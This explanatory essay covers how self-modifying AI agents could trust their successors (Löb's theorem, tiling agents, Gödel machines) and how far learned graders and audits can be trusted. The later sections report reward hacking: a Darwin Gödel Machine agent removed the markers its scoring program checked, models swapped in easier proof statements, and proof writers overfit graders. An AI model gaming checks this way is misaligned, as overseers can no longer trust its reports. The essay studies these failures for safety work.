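Starting with a hundred such axioms allows a hundred replacements before the theory falls back to PA. Starting at the first infinite stage, ω, lets the first agent choose any finite stage for its successor. The chain can then have any finite length, but the first agent's choice sets a maximum. Starting at a higher ordinal postpones this limit but doesn't remove it, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) reaches a related conclusion about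 intelligence, that under idealised assumptions an artificial general intelligence cannot create a more intelligent one without outside help.

### An endless descent

The chain of successors need not end if the theories are not well-ordered. Weaver notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two ways to construct infinite sequences in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's theory falls below a level fixed at the start.

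If the world runs step by step like a program, "nothing harmful ever happens" is a universal statement. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves no false universal statements, so the builder only has to prove that its successor's theory is consistent. The obvious idea is to let each theory Tₙ be PA plus "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". But all these theories are inconsistent:

1. Let S be the statement "some theory in the sequence is consistent". Every Tₙ proves S.
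2. So if any Tₙ is consistent, PA + S is consistent too.
3. PA + S therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.
4. By line 2, no Tₙ is consistent.

In 2013 Benja Fallenstein described an infinite descending sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. We can build one with the help of standard set theory. Let PAₘ be PA after m rounds of adding consistency. Now let Tₙ be PA plus this axiom: "if k is the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then PAₖ₋ₙ is consistent". If set theory is consistent, no such k exists and the axiom is true. Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases:

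- Set theory is consistent. It proves every axiom of Tₙ₊₁, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
- Set theory is inconsistent, and k is the smallest code of a contradiction. Tₙ can confirm by calculation that k is greater than n + 1. By its axiom, PAₖ₋ₙ is consistent. Once k is known, Tₙ₊₁ says only that PAₖ₋ₙ₋₁ is consistent, which is already an axiom of PAₖ₋ₙ. So Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Each successor is weaker than its builder, but all of them keep all of PA. A program can check proofs in these theories, so in principle an agent could use them. However, no agent in the chain can prove that every later step will work, because this would imply that set theory is consistent. The axiom is also contrived. The obvious reason to believe it is trust in set theory, and someone who trusts set theory could give the first agent a much stronger theory instead.

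### A parameter for the remaining steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom for every property φ:

If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

T includes these axioms, and the diagonal lemma lets them refer to T itself. T's theorems are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms add no requirement. If κ is 1, they require only that T's theorems hold for 0, and the argument continues by induction for larger numbers.

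An agent now acts only if T proves that nothing harmful will happen during the next κ steps. It can approve a copy of itself as follows:

1. Building the copy takes one step, which is harmless.
2. The copy acts only if T proves that nothing harmful will happen during the κ steps that follow.
3. If κ > 0, the axiom gives safety for κ − 1 of those steps. With the first step, that makes κ.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

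According to the LessWrong discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, these agents can always build another successor because they never discover anything about κ. This addresses the worry that κ will eventually run out.

The successor is exactly as strong as its builder, and a program could search for proofs in T. But T cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, the axiom for "0 = 1" would give T a proof of its own consistency. So the agent's usual proof, which covers κ steps, doesn't establish that even the next step is safe. People can conclude that it is because they can see from outside T that its theorems hold for every value of κ.

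Some goals require the agent to do something eventually, such as press a button. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that naive self-trust then leads to the "procrastination paradox". An agent reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button will be pressed, and that such proofs are right, so it doesn't need to press the button now. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. Requiring a proof that the button will be pressed within κ steps prevents this, because κ might be 0, but it also forbids any delay, even when waiting would be sensible.

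### Large cardinals and self-replacement in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method in HOL4. They began with the reflection principle described earlier. Assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists, this principle lets HOL4 conclude s from a proof of s in the version of HOL formalised inside it. The principle can't simply be repeated, because it doesn't apply to proofs that use that assumption themselves.

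One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If updates must leave the replacement mechanism and its proof checker unchanged, one use of reflection is enough. If updates may also change the mechanism, each version must rely on proofs about later versions that will themselves rely on proofs.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let I(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The current version, v₀, installs a version v only if it receives a proof of this statement:

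For every t, if I(t), then Safe(t, v).

The method then works like this:

1. Reflection turns the proof into a slightly weaker fact: for every t, if I(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).
2. If v₀ is safe apart from its replacement mechanism, then Safe(t + 1, v₀) only requires Safe(t, v) for every v that v₀ may install.
3. So for every t, if I(t + 1), then Safe(t + 1, v₀).
4. For t = 0, we verify v₀ separately, without its replacement mechanism. This gives "for every t, if I(t), then Safe(t, v₀)".

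The last statement has the same form as the one v₀ requires for v. Each reflection uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover. Every version can therefore use the same theory and rule, and the successor is as strong as its builder.

Users of v₀ must assume I(t) for every t to conclude that it is safe for any number of updates. Fallenstein and Kumar show that a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity, provides a model of HOL in which all of these assumptions hold. Someone who doubts such cardinals may doubt the safety proof, but the program doesn't have to calculate with them. This makes the method the closest of the logical proposals to practical use, though they left building a self-modifying system for future work.

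They also suggest using the method for an extensible prover, which could require a proof that whatever a new checker accepts is true. A replacement could then prove theorems that the old checker couldn't. Milawa instead requires a proof that the old checker could have accepted whatever the new one accepts.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes an agent that rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so will increase its utility. The agent starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the agent's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the agent's remaining life.

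The searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine, and for a proof of the "target theorem" about that program. The theorem states that running the program now gives higher utility than leaving the machine as it is. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs the program, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

According to Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, such a rewrite is better than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This is because a proof of the target theorem must already account for what could happen if the machine is left as it is, which includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later.

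The theorem assumes that the utility function can be formalised and that the axioms are consistent. Consistency is not enough, because a false axiom about the processor may contradict none of the others and still lead to a valid proof of a false target theorem. The rewrite is also optimal only relative to the searcher and its axioms, so it can count as optimal even if there is a far better program that the searcher would never find or prove useful.

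Schmidhuber accepts that Gödel's theorem forces the machine to ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, but argues that humans can't do much in such cases either. That seems wrong. People often adopt a better method because it has worked in trials.

Löb's theorem adds another restriction. Schmidhuber says that any proof of a target theorem also shows that the rewrite is good for all later rewrites it affects. This may be easy to prove if the change only makes a subroutine twice as fast, because the old and new versions could go on to make much the same rewrites. The machine can then compare the two versions without proving that those later rewrites are good. But a new searcher might make rewrites that the old one never would. To value these because they will come with proofs, the machine would need a reflection principle for its own axioms. So the machine can probably approve a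 faster successor of equal strength more easily than one that reasons differently.

The initial search is also slow. It tries short proof-finding programs first, and the bound on its running time grows exponentially with the length of the program it needs. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions multiplies the bound by 10²⁰. In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementation existed. Self-modifying programs built since then generally accept changes based on test results.

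### Whether an agent should demand proofs

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the whole approach. He argues that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. He also argues that an agent that proves things about its environment must start from assumed probabilities, such as the probability that its memory is reliable, and that because these assumptions are arbitrary, the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

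Defenders reply that errors accumulate when an agent changes itself many times. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the probability of at least one corruption after a million changes is about 63%. They know of no way other than formal proof to be confident enough in each change. Doubts about the environment also don't explain the Löbian obstacle, since an agent cannot approve even a copy that makes the same assumptions about the world.

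Hibbard is right that a proof about the world is only as reliable as its assumptions. The defenders' reply is strongest for the part of an agent that decides which changes to accept, because that part is a program with a precise specification, and an error in it could affect every later change. The reply is weaker for the rest of the agent, especially if people can notice and reverse a bad change. Demanding a proof for every action therefore seems excessive, but an agent that gives up proofs still needs some other reason to trust its successor.

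### Trust based on probabilities

Demski and colleagues recount that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Self-reference still causes trouble. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is less than 1/2". An agent that knows it gives G a probability below 1/2 should be certain that G is true, and an agent that knows it gives G a probability of 1/2 or more should be certain that G is false.

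Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided this in 2013 by making self-knowledge slightly imprecise. They required that if the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The agent then gives G a probability of exactly 1/2. It knows this probability to any desired accuracy but can't tell whether it is just below 1/2. They proved that some assignment of probabilities to all sentences meets this condition. A successor could use the same assignment and be as strong as its builder, but no real program could use it because it is not computable.

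Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that can be run in principle. Each day it assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and treats them as market prices, which it sets so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper also proves a self-trust theorem. Roughly, the algorithm's probability today for a sentence, conditional on its giving that sentence a probability above p on a later day, is at least p. If this failed persistently, a trader could profit from the difference.

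The later version has done more computation than the earlier one, so the successor is at least as strong as its builder. But the theorem holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day, and its threshold for p is slightly blurred. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. Even if an agent can trust its successor's beliefs, it may not be able to trust its successor's decisions. Demski and colleagues report that an attempt to base a decision theory on logical induction did not produce a tiling theorem.

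They have instead proved tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its successor if the agent doesn't prefer to modify that successor. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so each agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about the situation, and should therefore have little reason to bind its later self.

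In the simplest result, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. If the world is "fair", meaning that it rewards outward behaviour and not the way the agent thinks, then any plan that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. The researchers find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one.

A more realistic agent chooses each action separately, but may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses a green or red button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, so it might do better by rewriting itself to choose green both times.

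The strongest theorem therefore assumes that such problems do not arise, that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can estimate how good its best choice will be before working out what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent doesn't have to predict its own actions, so the result respects the Vingean principle, but only barely. The successor is as strong as its builder, but the results are mathematical sketches that no practical program can yet use.

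### Limits on automatic approval

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study gates, which are programs that must always halt and decide whether to accept an update. They call a gate sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. No gate can be both. Suppose a program improves on the current agent exactly when it outputs 1 on a certain input. A candidate can run the gate on its own code, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a candidate that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, because a gate that errs at most a third of the time could be turned into one that never errs by calculating the exact probability of each verdict.

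This theorem doesn't rule out an agent that demands proofs, because such an agent gives up completeness to keep soundness. The theorem also concerns gates that must judge every possible program, while a builder only has to judge the successor it has designed. The same reply applies to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which argues that handing verification to ever more capable supervisors reproduces the problem at every level. People have verified particular systems, including Milawa, even though no procedure can verify all possible ones.

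Another response is to weaken the requirement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. One can also limit the length of the proofs on which a successor may act. This leaves finitely many proofs, so the builder can in principle confirm that none of them leads to a false conclusion. But if the builder's own proof exceeds the limit, a successor with the same limit might not be able to approve a copy of itself.

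*Math for AI safety* (2026) includes an open problem about proof lengths in Löb's theorem, which are only partly known. If a system can prove "if s is provable, then s" in k symbols, how long might the shortest proof of s be? A good bound would show when the theorem starts to matter for agents with limited time and memory.

Moser and colleagues also show that the gate can test every candidate if it runs each one for a limited time and considers only a finite list of proposals. It is then sound and complete with respect to the score it measures. But they construct a chain of updates that each raise the measured score while lowering the true one.

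## When the new checker is a learned model

Developers already use neural networks to grade proofs, review code and rank research ideas. Nobody can prove such a network sound, so trust in it must rest on tests. Tests need cases with known answers, but people often want a learned grader where they lack those answers, because no formal checker applies and experts are slow or unsure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

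The risk depends on whether the model searches for proofs that a kernel then checks, translates an informal claim into a formal statement, or gives a verdict that nobody rechecks.

### Searching for proofs

In Hickey's chip project, AI agents wrote the Lean proofs, the kernel checked them, and no person reviewed them. Like any other proof-finding procedure, a model used this way adds nothing to the trusted base. A model can also safely choose which attempts to send to the kernel, since a bad choice can discard a valid proof but can't let an invalid one through. The remaining danger is that a model searching for anything the kernel accepts will find a kernel bug, as AI models did in 2026.

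### Translating a claim into a formal statement

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that a sorting program works, and the model formalises this as "for every input list, the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't justify trusting the program to sort.

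Models also make such changes when they get stuck. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes models that replace a question with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. If a person has already written the formal statement, a tool such as Comparator can confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement. Otherwise the accuracy of the translation becomes part of the trusted base.

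The kernel can help test a translation. Hickey had agents supply "certificates" with each specification. These are simpler statements, and the kernel confirms that they follow from the specification. A certificate is often an ordinary software test turned into a theorem. For the sorting program, a natural certificate is that the input 3, 1, 2 gives the output 1, 2, 3. This doesn't follow from the faulty specification, so the attempt to prove it would fail and expose the gap. Someone who reads only the certificates may miss some of what the agents proved, but everything they read will have been proved. Certificates don't help with a requirement that nobody thought to test.

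Another check is to have two models translate the claim separately and then prove in the kernel that their statements are equivalent. This catches slips by one model but not a misreading that both share, which is a real possibility if they learned from similar text.

Hickey also tried to prevent mistakes before any proof began. Each objective started as prose, which was reviewed for gaps and inconsistencies. Hickey then answered questions in a recorded interview and set the criteria for success. Agents that wrote proofs were not allowed to weaken a statement to make it provable.

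Over two weeks of the mathematical work, the list of errors that the kernel and the agents had caught reached 256, including type errors in statements and claims with the wrong scope. No incorrect proof entered the record, but the kernel could not count the faulty statements that everyone missed. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, and a less experienced user would probably miss more.

### How many audits bound an error rate

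Even when a model's verdict is final, its users can have experts recheck a sample. Suppose a grader has accepted a large batch of proofs and a fraction p of them are wrong. If experts recheck n proofs chosen at random, the chance that they find no wrong proofs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they find none, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%.

If the error rate p is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n random audits falls below 5% at n = 299. More generally, n audits without an error rule out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. If the experts find one error, they need about 60% more audits in total to rule out the same rates.

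| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed if none finds an error | Audits needed if one finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Reaching high confidence through audits takes many of them, because halving the error bound requires doubling their number. In a probabilistic proof system, by contrast, each repetition of a test can halve the chance of error, so 20 repetitions can reduce it to about one in a million.

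The calculation assumes that the experts are always right. If they notice only half of the errors, 299 clean audits rule out error rates above 2%, not 1%.

It also applies only to the mix of submissions that the sample came from. Suppose a grader accepts every valid proof and 2% of invalid ones. If half of 10,000 submissions are valid, it accepts 5,000 valid proofs and 100 invalid ones, so about 2% of its acceptances are wrong. If only 1% are valid, as might happen on harder problems, the same grader accepts 100 valid proofs and 198 invalid ones, so about two thirds of its acceptances are wrong.

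### Why the bound fails under optimisation

The bound is much less useful when a program produces outputs in order to pass the grader. Suppose the grader accepts 1% of invalid proofs, and a proof-writing model keeps trying a problem it can't solve until something passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that an invalid proof gets through is 63% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% after 300.

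Training against the grader is worse than repeated sampling, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a reward. Suppose the grader always accepts a certain misuse of a standard theorem, and one accepted proof in 100,000 contains that mistake. An audit of 299 proofs has only a 0.3% chance of including one. But once the proof-writing model has been rewarded for the mistake a few times, training can make it common. The audit only sampled proofs written before training, so it is weak evidence about how easily training could lead the model to the mistake.

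A new audit after training gives a valid bound again, but only for that version of the proof-writing model. If the developers use the audit results to train the grader or the writer further, they need another audit. The mistakes most likely to remain after several rounds are those the experts also miss.

Users may already encounter this problem in released models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is only one commentator's impression.

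### A grader for the grader in DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a model that both writes and grades proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which no kernel can check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They started with proofs that an earlier model had written for 17,503 contest problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions and 0 for a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a grader to write a critique and a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

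This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the grader earns the full reward for scoring it 0, even when its critique misses the real flaw and reports one that doesn't exist. Mathematicians therefore scored some critiques as well, and the researchers used these scores to train a second grader, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of the critique.

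The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the grader had learned to write critiques that it rates highly. Some of the rise may therefore reflect critiques that get higher ratings without being better.

As the proofs improved, people needed more time to find the remaining errors. The researchers therefore automated the labelling of new proofs:

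1. The grader writes several separate critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier judges each critique that reports a flaw several times. The critique stands if most of these judgements support it.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score stand, the proof receives that score.
4. If no critique reports a flaw that stands up, the proof receives a 1.
5. The remaining proofs go to human experts or are thrown away.

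In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

The procedure protects better against imaginary flaws than against missed ones. The meta-verifier examines only flaws that a critique has reported, so the only protection against a missed flaw is to write more critiques. If each critique has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, 64 critiques will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But all 64 will miss it if the grader can't recognise that kind of flaw at all. The faulty proof then receives a 1, and the next version of the grader learns from that label.

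The proof writer and the grader are likely to share blind spots because the researchers started each round's writer from the grader's network. They found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws, so they based 24% of the writer's reward on how accurately it assessed its own proof and 76% on the proof itself.

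For the hardest contests, the system started with 64 candidate proofs per problem and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best candidates for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts judged that it had completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120; the best human contestant scored 90.

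These results are good evidence about the grader because the experts examined proofs that the system had already optimised against it. But the sample is small. All 20 complete solutions had passed all 64 checks, and even if no flawed proof also passed, 20 acceptances without an error rule out only error rates above 14%.

Another comparison is weaker because DeepSeek's own final grader judged it. DeepSeek's model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics tested on the company's own set of 91 problems, but it had an advantage because it was trained to satisfy that grader and the other models were not.

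### Acceptance by benchmark in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the proof and tests each change on coding tasks. Software tests rather than a neural network judge the results, but acceptance still rests on a measured score, as it does for a learned checker.

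The system begins with one coding agent, a Python program that directs a fixed language model. In each step, an agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen. The system chooses parents for later versions from this archive, favoring agents with higher scores and fewer working offspring. Keeping weaker versions proved useful, since the ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark included two that scored lower than their own parents.

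After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%, but this was measured on the same 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. With only 50 tasks, a difference this large could arise by chance, but choosing the highest scorer among many versions also favours those that were lucky on those tasks.

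Tests under other conditions confirmed that most of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, without any selection on that benchmark. When a newer language model replaced the one used in the search, the same agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original agent scored 19%.

A benchmark can't protect qualities that it doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues call higher scores necessary but insufficient, and warn that repeated changes could make an agent less safe while its score rises. In a side experiment, they scored agents on how rarely they falsely reported using a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program looked for, even though its instructions had forbidden this.

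The agents couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. If they could, an agent might gain influence by changing the rules rather than by improving. The follow-up *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the original system also used a fixed, handwritten method to generate instructions for each improvement. The new system can rewrite the part that modifies agents, which makes it more flexible but leaves less of the process fixed.

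### Grading research when experts disagree

An audit needs someone who can recognise a wrong answer, but for research proposals even experts may disagree about which answers are wrong. In 2023, in an early attempt to train models beyond their supervisors' ability, OpenAI researchers trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one. The strong model often did better than the weaker one, but the researchers knew this only because they had the correct answers, which users of a learned grader may lack.

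*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

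Before discussion, other researchers agreed with a researcher's preference only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences the researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only those preferences where the two scores also differed by at least two points. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time.

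The models scored between 41% and 60%. The best was Claude Fable 5, which scored 48% with brief reasoning and 60% at the highest reasoning setting. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

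Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the comparison favours people because the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought this was too little time for either side to form a considered opinion.

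These objections weaken the comparison between models and people, but they don't show that any of the tested models is a trustworthy judge. If experienced researchers disagree with 23% of the benchmark's labels, a test against those labels can't show that a grader is wrong only 1% of the time. More data alone won't solve this. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone runs an experiment, but their labels are also proxies for the truth, derived from reviewers' opinions.

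Models do much better when an experiment settles the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The human attempts came from 24 experts, with at least two per problem. This measures skill at finding a good solution when a score is available, so it doesn't show that the model could judge a proposal without running it.

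Anthropic used this difference to decide what to automate. Its automated alignment researchers, built in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to correct known faults in a model, one at a time, and use a benchmark to test whether each correction works. Anthropic considers this comparatively safe because errors can't get through as a result of flawed human judgement. However, each agent tries to raise its benchmark scores over many attempts, so a high score may partly reflect weaknesses in the benchmark. Each correction still needs testing on cases not used in the search.
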